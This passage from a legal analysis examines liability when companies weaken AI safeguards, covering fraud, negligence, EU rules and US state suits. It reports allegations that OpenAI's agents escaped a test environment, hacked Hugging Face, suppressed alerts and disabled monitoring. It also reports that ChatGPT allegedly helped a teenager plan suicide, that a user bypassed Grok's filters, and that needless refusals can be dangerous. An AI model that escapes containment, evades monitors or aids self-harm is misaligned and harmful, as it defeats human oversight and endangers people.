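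xAI has meanwhile gone to court against a user. Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026) reported in July that the company was suing somebody it accused of getting around Grok's safeguards to make illegal images. If the user had to defeat a working filter, xAI looks more like a victim of his conduct than a participant in it. But the claim also invites the user's lawyers to ask for the filter's settings and change history, which would show whether there was much for him to get around.

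## Civil claims that need less than knowledge

An accomplice has to want the crime to succeed, and few companies want that. Most civil claims require much less. The customer in the van can sue the camping retailer for carelessness without proving what anyone there believed. Fraud requires more than carelessness, and the False Claims Act, the federal statute in the *Science Applications* case, falls between the two. Justice Kennedy's objection in *Global-Tech* that judges shouldn't stretch the word "knowledge" doesn't apply to the Act, because Congress itself wrote deliberate ignorance into the Act's definition.

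### The False Claims Act

The False Claims Act applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money or causes someone else to submit one. "Knowingly" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and the government doesn't have to prove an intent to defraud. It recovers three times its loss, plus a penalty of $14,308 to $28,619 (as of 2025) for each false claim. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money, which gives an engineer who objected to disabling a safeguard a financial reason to come forward.

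The Supreme Court explained these mental states in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023). Whistleblowers had sued two pharmacy chains, SuperValu and Safeway, over the "usual and customary" prices they reported to Medicare and Medicaid. The chains sold many drugs at a discount but allegedly reported their higher list prices. An appeals court ruled for the chains because "usual and customary" could reasonably mean the list price, even if nobody at the companies had read it that way at the time.

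The justices unanimously disagreed. Justice Thomas wrote that the Act depends on what defendants believed when they submitted their claims, not on what a reasonable person might have believed. A company therefore can't escape liability just because its lawyers later think of an innocent interpretation. When the SuperValu case went to trial in 2025, jurors found that the company had knowingly submitted false claims but that the government had lost no money as a result.

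Thomas described deliberately ignorant people as being aware of a "substantial risk" that their statements are false and intentionally avoiding confirming it. He cited *Global-Tech*, although that case requires belief in a "high probability". The difference rarely matters under the Act, because someone who is aware of a substantial and unjustified risk and submits the claim anyway is reckless, which is enough. The justices left open whether a company is also reckless if it misses a risk so obvious that it should have noticed.

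The government alleged that Omnicare, a CVS-owned pharmacy company that supplies drugs to care homes, kept dispensing drugs after prescriptions had expired or run out of refills. It also alleged that Omnicare's computer systems "rolled over" old prescriptions by giving them new numbers. In April 2025 a federal jury in New York found that Omnicare had submitted more than 3.3 million false claims between 2010 and 2018, which cost the government $135.6 million.

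In July the judge tripled that amount and added $542 million in penalties, for a total of about $949 million. Even at $5,500 a claim, the minimum for the older claims, the penalties would have exceeded $18 billion and raised a serious problem under the constitutional ban on excessive fines. CVS called the case a dispute over a technical record-keeping rule and pointed out that nobody had claimed any patient was harmed. Omnicare filed for bankruptcy that September.

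### Billing software that completes every claim

Suppose a chain of clinics uses AI to read doctors' notes and choose the billing codes for 50,000 Medicare claims a year. The software flags 4,000 codes as doubtful, and a human checks each one before the claim goes out. These checks show that 30% of the flagged codes would overcharge Medicare, by an average of $60. The billing manager has read these results, but because the checks delay payment, she has the vendor tune the software to complete every claim without flagging doubtful codes.

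Over the next year, the clinics submit about 1,200 false claims that the checks would have caught. Medicare loses $72,000, so triple damages would be $216,000. The minimum penalties would add about $17.2 million, though after Omnicare a judge might well reduce them.

The manager would have a decent defense under *Global-Tech*. She thought each doubtful code had a 30% chance of being wrong, and if Simons is right, a "high probability" means more than 50%. The False Claims Act removes that defense, because 30% is a substantial risk and faster payment is a poor reason for taking it. The government's case is also stronger because the software had marked particular claims. If the manager had known only that about 2.4% of all claims were wrong, she could argue that every large biller makes some mistakes.

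The manager would be in a much better position if she had tested the new version on 500 old claims, found almost no errors and honestly believed the result. The vendor's liability depends on what its own employees believed. If they had seen the 30% figure and still sold the clinics a setting that hid the doubtful codes, the vendor could be liable for causing the false claims. If the manager never told them about the checks, they may have thought they were removing clutter.

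### Negligence and defective products

The retailer doesn't bill the government, so the customer in the van can't use the False Claims Act. His simplest claim is negligence, and he may also have product liability claims. The removal of a safeguard supports each claim.

| Claim | What the customer must show | How the removed notice helps | How the retailer might answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The retailer took less care than a reasonable company would have | The retailer had a precaution and gave it up | The notice did no good, or another safeguard did the same job |
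| Defective design | The chatbot was more dangerous than customers would expect, or its risks outweighed its benefits | A safer design existed, because the retailer had used it | The notice made the chatbot worse overall |
| Failure to warn | The retailer knew or should have known of the danger and didn't warn adequately | Earlier customers got a warning | The terms of use already said that answers could be wrong |

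In all three, he must also show that the problem caused his injury. That could be difficult if, as in the earlier example, the notice would have had only a 40% chance of saving him.

People injured by AI often have trouble naming the precaution that the company should have taken. Arguing that a developer should have trained its model better isn't enough, because the developer will ask how. If the company removed a safeguard, the injured person can argue that it should have kept that safeguard. The company's records may also show what the safeguard cost and how well it worked.

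Under the federal rules of evidence, a plaintiff can't use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence or a defect, since companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. If the retailer restores the notice the day after the poisoning, the jury may never hear about it. But the rule doesn't keep out evidence that the retailer removed the notice before the poisoning.

Negligence law limits the advantage a company might seem to gain by never installing a notice, because a plaintiff can point to precautions that other companies take. In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a report for the research organization RAND, Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) expect AI developers to face a greater risk of liability if they don't follow the industry's leading safety practices.

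They also consider whether courts might treat some AI development as "abnormally dangerous", a category that includes blasting with explosives. A company doing abnormally dangerous work is strictly liable, meaning it pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Ayres and Balkin's approach depends more on whether a company took reasonable care. Strict liability would help injured people, who can't easily find out what care a developer took. But it would also make companies pay for accidents they couldn't reasonably have prevented, which could make useful products more expensive or keep them off the market. The choice matters less when a company has turned off a working safeguard, because the plaintiff already has good evidence of carelessness.

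Some real cases resemble the one in the van. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he put off care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Any record of a decision to remove medical warnings would help his case.

Negligence is harder to prove when the harm comes from someone else's crime. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the Florida State University shooting, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A company that had switched off its threat monitor would find it harder to argue that it couldn't have known, because it would have helped cause its own ignorance.

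### Punitive damages

Punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant, usually require proof of a worse state of mind than negligence. In California, a plaintiff in an injury case can get them by proving that the defendant acted despicably and with "conscious disregard" for other people's safety. The proof must be clear and convincing, which is a higher standard than for the rest of the case.

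An Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over the Pinto, but the company had already lost a civil case in California over a fire in another Pinto. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), an appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge had reduced from the jury's award of $125 million. The California jurors saw Ford's crash tests and cost comparisons, and the standard of proof was lower than in a criminal trial. An AI company that prosecutors would struggle to convict could therefore still be liable for punitive damages.

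If the retailer's manager turned off a monitor after an alarming first report, a jury could take that as evidence of conscious disregard without deciding whether she met the *Global-Tech* test. But the retailer would owe punitive damages in California only if an officer, director or "managing agent" (someone with real authority over company policy) was personally at fault or authorized or approved the conduct. If only a junior engineer was careless, the retailer would have to compensate the customer but wouldn't owe punitive damages.

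### Hidden doubts as deception

The retailer's decision to hide its chatbot's doubts looks a lot like deception. To prove fraud, the customer would have to show that the retailer made a false statement about something important, knew it was false or was reckless about its truth, and meant customers to rely on it. He would also have to show that he reasonably relied on it and suffered harm. Jake Moffatt won against Air Canada on a claim of negligent misrepresentation, which requires carelessness instead of knowledge.

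The chatbot's answer that the heater was safe is clearly a statement. Advertising is harder to use, because courts treat vague boasts as "puffery" that no sensible person relies on. Florida's complaint against OpenAI, filed on June 1, 2026, includes both vague and specific examples. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", which a court might dismiss as puffery. OpenAI also said that its ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance" on realistic data science tasks, a claim an expert could test.

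The missing notice is an omission, and silence usually isn't fraud unless the company had a duty to speak. One common exception is a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. Regular customers of the retailer had learned that doubtful answers came with a notice, so they could reasonably assume that an answer without one was reliable. A new customer would have a weaker argument because he hadn't learned to expect a notice.

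The retailer's sales figures show that the notice changed what people bought, which helps the customer prove that it mattered. He must still show that he himself would have acted differently.

State consumer protection statutes avoid some of these difficulties. According to Florida's complaint, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive under that state's statute if it would probably mislead a reasonable consumer and leave them worse off. The state doesn't have to find a customer who believed a particular statement. It can seek up to $10,000 for each "willful" violation, but "willful" here means that the company "knew or should have known" its conduct was unfair or deceptive. That is essentially a negligence standard, so the state doesn't need to prove willful blindness. The poisoned customer would still need another claim, because the statute doesn't cover personal injury claims.

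Florida alleges that OpenAI's advertisements don't disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong. OpenAI can reply that the chat window has long displayed a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. That reply is a good response to an accusation that OpenAI hid the general risk, but it would be a poor one for a company that removed a notice from particular doubtful answers, because a general warning doesn't show users which answers to check.

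### Garcia and Raine

Two families have brought such claims over harm they attribute to long relationships with chatbots. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the Character.AI app, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that the company designed its chatbots to seem human, made children dependent on them and failed to protect minors. She also sued Google, alleging that it helped develop the technology.

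Character Technologies argued that the chatbots' words were protected speech and that its app wasn't a product. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. She held that the app was a product insofar as Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed, and she wasn't prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbots' output was speech. This distinction matters for safeguards because a missing age check concerns the app's design, while a bad answer about a heater is closer to an idea, and many courts have kept ideas out of product liability law.

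A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway did not find that the app caused Sewell's death. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, and no jury decided the case.

*Raine v. OpenAI* is more directly about weakened safeguards. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide following long conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that the chatbot helped him plan his death and offered to help write a suicide note. In an amended complaint that October, they alleged that OpenAI had twice relaxed its rules on self-harm, which had originally required the model to refuse to discuss the subject. In May 2024, shortly before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI allegedly told the model to keep such conversations going. In February 2025, it allegedly took self-harm off its list of prohibited subjects and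 told the model to take care instead.

If these allegations are accurate, OpenAI replaced a blocking safeguard with an instruction that left more to the model's judgment. That wasn't necessarily careless, because a flat refusal can leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to, and a supportive conversation that leads to professional help could be safer. The Raines would have a much stronger case if internal records showed that OpenAI made the changes to keep users talking, or that somebody warned the new rules were dangerous.

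The Raines also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The flags don't prove that any employee knew about Adam, but a jury could ask why a careful company would collect them and not act. OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT hadn't caused his death. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts long before he used it, and that he had broken its terms of use by bypassing its protections.

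Florida's complaint also alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day and cut months of safety tests to one week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. Cutting a test short is a deliberate action that can keep a company from learning something. But the allegation is mainly that executives were in a hurry, which fits recklessness or negligence better than willful blindness. Willful blindness would require evidence that they thought the tests would very probably reveal a particular danger.

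Many private suits against OpenAI in California are now coordinated in one proceeding, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). In November 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

### Florida and eight other states

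Florida's civil suit, which is separate from its criminal investigation of OpenAI, has ten counts against OpenAI and Altman, including deception, negligence, design defect, failure to warn and public nuisance. Florida describes public nuisance as an annoyance to the community or harm to public health. The state reserves the right to seek punitive damages for gross negligence.

The required state of mind still matters for the fraud count. Florida alleges that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT isn't safe for teenagers. "Should have known" normally describes negligence, so to prove fraud the state would need to show that OpenAI knew, or was at least reckless. The design claim has a different weakness. One of the "alternative designs" Florida proposes is keeping OpenAI's safety research teams instead of dissolving them. A team isn't a design, so the state would have to identify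 something in ChatGPT that such a team would have changed.

A federal judge returned the case to state court in September, as Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. On September 28, Florida asked for a temporary injunction, a court order that would apply while the case continues. According to Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, the state wants to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, from letting minors in Florida use ChatGPT and from misrepresenting its accuracy. To support its motion, the state cites AI executives' calls for regulation, arguing that they "have asked the government to tie them to the mast".

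A company's public support for regulation isn't an admission that it broke the law. The request about accuracy follows from a deception claim, since a court can order a company to correct its advertising. To get a halt to new models, the state would have to show much more than misleading advertisements.

On October 14 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, and also that it falsely presented ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". Their examples include dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. Nine state courts may therefore consider many of the same claims and could reach different answers.

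### California and the nonprofits

California's suit comes closest to alleging that OpenAI disabled safeguards. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it on November 16, 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but "deliberately omits or removes these protections" during training and experiments (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

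The suit relies on public nuisance and on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. A state doesn't have to prove intent under that law, but knowledge matters more for the nuisance claim. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court required proof that paint companies actually knew lead paint was hazardous when they promoted it for use inside homes. If a court applied that rule to OpenAI, willful blindness might become relevant again.

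Bonta's evidence is mostly about what OpenAI already knew. He alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that OpenAI ignored signs of escapes in the weeks before the July attack, according to Smalley. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", as quoted by Huo (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. It also points to OpenAI's report that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

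Developers have a good reason to remove some safeguards in a test. They can't learn much about whether a model can carry out a cyberattack if it refuses to try. OpenAI's decision to remove protections should therefore be judged by whether its isolated test environment adequately replaced them. The NTSB applied similar reasoning when it criticized Uber for turning off Volvo's safety systems without fully replacing them.

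Bonta wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up profits from the practices and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also said it had published technical and independent reports, notified affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. Those steps may affect what a judge orders, but they don't rebut the allegation that OpenAI was careless before July.

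Four days earlier, the Alliance for Secure AI, Public Citizen and two other nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under the same unfair competition law. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reported that the nonprofits want to block the companies' development of AI models. The nonprofits allege in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* that the companies know "there is no reliable method to control their AI systems". They cite warnings from the companies' own executives, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly".

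Those warnings make it hard for the companies to deny that they knew about the general danger. But they are weak evidence that a company knew a particular model would cause a particular harm, and a court might not want to punish executives for speaking frankly about risk. The nonprofits also have to show that they lost money or property because of the companies' practices, which a state attorney general doesn't have to do. California's Supreme Court made this easier in 2023 by holding that an organization can count staff time and other resources it spends responding to a threat to its mission.

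Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so at the start of December both November suits were still only allegations.

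## Laws and bills written for AI

California's case against OpenAI relies heavily on what the company learned about its own systems, including that it allegedly lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A competitor that never looked for such failures would have no count to disclose. When liability depends on what a company knew or suspected, a company that tests its systems can face more legal risk than one that doesn't. Several legislatures have written AI laws that reduce this advantage for companies that don't test, and a few have written laws that preserve it.

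### Why a company might prefer not to test

Suppose the camping retailer tests its chatbot on 100 heater questions, finds 30 wrong answers, and rewrites the instructions until only two are wrong. A competitor with the same chatbot never tests it, so its chatbot still gets 30 in 100 wrong. The competitor's chatbot is 15 times as likely to be wrong, but only the retailer has a file showing that it knew some heater answers were still wrong. If one of those answers injures somebody, a lawyer can use the file to argue for recklessness and punitive damages. The retailer has a good reply, because a company that removes 28 of 30 errors is hardly disregarding safety. But a manager who expects to give that reply under oath may wonder whether to run the test.

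Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) describe the same problem for developers in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*. Developers reduce false answers partly by having people rate a model's answers or write better ones, then training the model on the results. This human feedback makes the model safer, but it also creates evidence that the company knew the model could cause a particular kind of harm. Where a claim requires at least recklessness, developers might protect themselves "by not inquiring into what their model says or why".

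Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act could make this worse. The federal statute protects websites from most liability for what other people post, but it is unclear how far it covers text that a model writes. Henderson and colleagues point out that a system that copies strangers' posts word for word, even posts encouraging suicide, might have immunity. A developer that trains its model to avoid such posts and write something better might lose that immunity, even though one of the statute's original purposes was to encourage companies to filter harmful content.

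They suggest that a broader doctrine of willful blindness would ease the problem. Every AI company now knows that models make some false statements, so if this general knowledge were enough, a company would gain little by refusing to look for particular ones. But the careful retailer would then also count as a knowing wrongdoer from the day it launched its chatbot. American courts have mostly required more than general knowledge. In the copyright case *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), an appeals court held that willful blindness could substitute for knowledge of specific infringements, but that a general awareness that users were infringing was not enough.

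Henderson and colleagues would drop the state-of-mind requirement for defamation by AI. Under their "safe harbor," a company would be liable only if it hadn't used standard practices to reduce false statements. Those practices might include human feedback and a procedure for correcting persistent errors that people report. This would reverse the positions of the two retailers, because the first retailer's testing would help it show that it deserved protection, while the second would have no such evidence.

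The safe harbor needs a limit, though, because a company might follow every listed practice and still ignore a report that its chatbot was telling people to run heaters in closed vans. If protection ended whenever a company learned of a specific danger, companies would again have a reason to avoid learning about dangers. A duty to test and keep the results would make avoiding that knowledge much riskier. American banks already have such a duty for suspicious transactions.

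### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them, which includes understanding their limits, overriding their output and stopping them. Under Article 26, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to trained people with the necessary authority, and monitor the system. They must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and notify the provider and the authorities.

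An employer that turns off the log of its hiring software could therefore break the law even if nobody there suspected that the software was making mistakes. Authorities don't have to prove knowledge, but when they set the fine, they consider whether the violation was intentional or negligent and how they found out about it, including whether the company told them. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though the maximum is lower for small companies.

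Under Article 25, a deployer that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's much heavier duties. A modification is substantial if the original provider didn't plan for it in its safety assessment and it affects either the system's compliance with the Act or its intended purpose. An employer that rewrites a hiring tool so that it no longer sends doubtful rankings to a recruiter has probably made a substantial modification. If the provider had supplied a switch for that step and assessed the system with it both on and off, turning it off wouldn't be a substantial modification, although it might still violate the instructions.

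None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. In July 2026, the European Union published amendments that delay the duties until December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly. Removing a human check from an old hiring tool could be such a change, so an employer that weakens a safeguard might lose the exemption.

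The amendments also make it harder for a deployer that becomes a provider to claim ignorance, because the original provider must tell it about known limitations and failures and give it access for testing. But the original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned certain AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. The ban covers systems built to make such images. It also covers systems that can foreseeably and reproducibly make them without significant technical modification, if those systems lack reasonable safeguards to "reliably prevent" the images and to correct reported misuse.

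The company in the earlier example removed its image generator's block on undressing people in photographs. An American prosecutor would have to prove that the company intended users to make such images, while a European regulator could rely on the missing block. The company might argue that the European ban covers putting a system on the market and that it removed the block later. That argument looks weak if the removal came with a new version, and the requirement to correct reported misuse suggests that safeguards have to keep working after launch. A deployer that only uses the system breaks the ban only if its purpose is to make such images.

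### European claims for compensation

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers compensation for injured people, and member states must apply it through their national laws to products that enter the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers are strictly liable for defects, regardless of what they knew or intended. A company also counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it. Even if a product was safe when first sold, its manufacturer can be liable for a defect caused by a later software update under its control. Removing a safeguard through an update could create such a defect.

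The directive's rules on evidence are particularly useful against a company that has hidden something. Once an injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product violated a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the injured person may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

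These rules only partly solve the incentive problem. A company that never kept logs has none to disclose, so it avoids the presumption for failing to disclose evidence. But the missing logs may make the case harder to prove, which could help the injured person qualify for the easier standard.

The customer in the van would face another obstacle, because the directive's preamble excludes mere information from the definition of a product. In a 2021 decision under the old directive, the EU's highest court held that a newspaper wasn't a defective product even though it advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. American courts have reached similar results, and Henderson and colleagues cite one that refused to hold the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia liable for depicting a deadly mushroom as edible. The customer would have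 to argue that the software was defective because it had lost its notice, not just that its answer was wrong. Judge Conway drew a similar line between design and ideas in *Garcia*.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, for claims based on fault. In some cases, if the deployer of a high-risk system had failed to follow its instructions, monitor it properly or suspend it when necessary, courts could have presumed that this fault caused the harm. That would have helped people harmed after somebody turned off a monitor, since causation is often the hardest part of their case. The Commission saw no prospect of agreement and withdrew the proposal in 2025, so claims against careless deployers still depend mostly on each country's ordinary law.

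### Safety plans in California and New York

California and New York are among the American states that require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must follow the plan and, within 30 days of any material change to it, publish the new version and their reasons.

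Suppose a developer promises in its plan that a monitor will check every action its most capable agents take. If the developer turns off the monitor to save computing power and leaves the plan unchanged, it has broken its own plan and therefore the law. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation and wouldn't have to prove that anyone foresaw a catastrophe.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for the largest developers, about whether they follow their plans. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption doesn't protect an executive who sincerely but unreasonably assures the public that the monitor is running, which removes much of the benefit of not checking.

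SB 53 is weak because it lets each developer write its own plan. A plan that promises to monitor agents "as appropriate" is much harder to break than one that names the monitor, so careful developers who make specific promises take on more legal risk. SB 53 also doesn't help the customer in the van, because it addresses catastrophic risks and a wrong answer about one heater is not one.

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. Its penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

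### Intent in Texas and notice in Colorado

The main bans in Texas's AI law, by contrast, require intent. The law has been in force since January 1, 2026, and applies to almost anyone who develops or deploys an AI system in the state. For example, nobody may develop or deploy a system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" suicide, violence or crime. A company that removed a suicide filter to keep users talking wouldn't violate this ban unless it also aimed to encourage suicide. Proving willful blindness wouldn't help the state, because it can substitute for knowledge but not for intent.

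The Texas law gives a company a defense if it discovers a violation through its own testing, including attempts to make the system misbehave. This is a sensible way to address the incentive to avoid testing, but the law doesn't much need it. Liability depends on intent, and a company doesn't have to test its system to know whether it intended to encourage violence. The defense would matter much more in a statute that punished recklessness.

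Colorado passed a broader AI act in 2024, with duties to manage risk and assess a system's impact, but it never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, almost seven weeks before the old act was due to start, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The new statute covers only tools that influence important decisions about people, so an ordinary shopping chatbot is exempt if nobody markets or configures it for such decisions and its terms prohibit that use.

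The statute makes companies keep track of changes to safeguards but doesn't generally forbid the changes. According to the text from the Colorado General Assembly, a developer must notify deployers within a reasonable time when it changes a tool's "risk mitigation". Deployers must keep records of their compliance for at least three years, which may include change histories and "documentation of material mitigation changes". Someone refused a loan can ask for a review, where commercially reasonable, by a person who doesn't simply accept the tool's output. A lender that replaced its reviewers with a button that approved every result would probably violate this requirement, whatever its managers believed.

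One provision of Colorado's law, though, rewards ignorance. A company that makes a component isn't a developer if somebody builds it into a covered tool without the company's "actual knowledge", so a firm that sells a general scoring model might avoid asking what its customers do with it. If the firm already believed that landlords were using the model to screen tenants, the state could argue that avoiding the question amounted to knowledge, as in *Global-Tech*. The firm would reply that the same statute uses "knows or reasonably should know" elsewhere, so "actual" must exclude anything less than real knowledge. No court has decided which reading is right.

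Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must give companies 60 days to fix a violation if a fix is possible, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). A company that has disabled a required review may therefore be able to avoid a lawsuit by restoring it. The statute gives injured people no new right to sue, but it sets out how to divide fault between developers and deployers in discrimination suits under existing law. According to the law firm Lathrop GPM, deployers are liable for their own acts, and contracts that shift this liability to someone else are void.

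### Florida's proposal and bills in Congress

In September 2026, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier, who was investigating OpenAI, called for criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in criminal activity (Perry, *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*, 2026). The penalties would apply to companies with "practical control" over a chatbot's design, training, deployment and safety settings (WUWF, *AG Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes*, 2026). These companies could face large fines, payments to victims, a court-ordered monitor and a suspension of their activity in Florida.

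Practical control is a good test of who should answer for a safeguard. It could cover both a developer that weakened a model's refusals in training and a deployer that turned off a filter, without holding either responsible for settings it couldn't change. But control doesn't show what a company knew or intended. If a bill required only control and a user's crime, a company could be guilty despite taking every reasonable precaution. Requiring intent to help the criminal would add little to existing law on accomplices. A middle option would be to require that the company knowingly or recklessly weakened a protection.

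Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would let people sue AI developers in federal court for defective design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about a product. Most of these claims would require showing that the developer failed to use reasonable care, but a developer could also be strictly liable for an unreasonably dangerous product. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, and the modification or misuse caused the harm.

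Whether the retailer modified its chatbot by hiding the notice might depend on what the developer had authorized. If the developer had forbidden removing the notice, the retailer would look much more like the maker of a new product. If the developer had supplied a switch to turn the notice off, the customer might have a better claim against the developer for a design that made the notice so easy to remove. Congress hasn't passed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

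Other federal proposals would preempt, or displace, some of the state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, has narrower preemption and stronger rules on audits and incident reports, according to Capitol Releases. It would displace California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois statute.

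In return, the bill would create a federal version of the same duties. According to a summary from the Office of Representative Trahan (2026), large developers would have to publish and follow safety plans, and a new official in the Commerce Department would license outside auditors. That official would also have 180 days to write rules on when a change to a model or plan is significant, which could determine whether a developer may quietly weaken a safeguard. The bill leaves out the June draft's whistleblower protections. This is a serious omission because an engineer who saw somebody turn off a monitor may be the only person willing to report it.

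A Senate draft goes further. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* in September that negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, and that the draft would override state AI laws. A duty of care would remove much of the advantage of not testing. But if courts read the preemption clause broadly enough to cover ordinary negligence law, the customer in the van could lose his simplest claim. A narrow clause like the one in the FRONTIER Act is much less likely to affect that claim.

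The table shows where each measure stood in early December 2026.

| Law or proposal | Whom it binds | Mental state | Does changing a safeguard matter? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Providers and deployers | None, though it affects the fine | Yes, and it can turn a deployer into a provider | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU ban on sexual image systems | Mainly providers | None for providers without adequate safeguards | Yes, a missing safeguard can trigger the ban | Applies |
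| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers and some companies that modify products | None | Yes, if it makes the product defective | Applies to products marketed after December 9, 2026 |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Providers and deployers | Fault | Yes, it could have helped to prove causation | Withdrawn |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers and some deployers | Reasonable care or strict liability | Yes, if it is a substantial modification | Bill |
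| California SB 53 | The largest developers | None for breaking a plan; reasonable good faith excuses a false statement | Yes, if the plan promises the safeguard | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | The largest developers | Similar to California | Similar to California | From January 2027 |
| Texas AI law | Most developers and deployers | Intent | Only as evidence of intent | In force |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers of decision tools | Mostly none; knowledge for some developers | Yes, for notices, records and human review | From January 2027, unless xAI's challenge delays it |
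| Florida proposal | Companies with practical control | Depends on the eventual bill | Safety settings help to show control | Proposal |
| FRONTIER Act | The largest developers | None for breaking a plan | Yes, under rules still to be written | Bill |

### How wide liability should be

The main argument against wider liability is that it makes companies too cautious. Henderson and colleagues warn that a developer afraid of defamation suits might build a model that makes only positive statements about people, or none at all. Such a model could withhold true information about a sexual predator or fail to help a history student with unpleasant facts. Needless refusals can also be dangerous. If the retailer's chatbot refused to answer any question about heaters, it would not tell a customer using one in a closed van to turn it off and get out.

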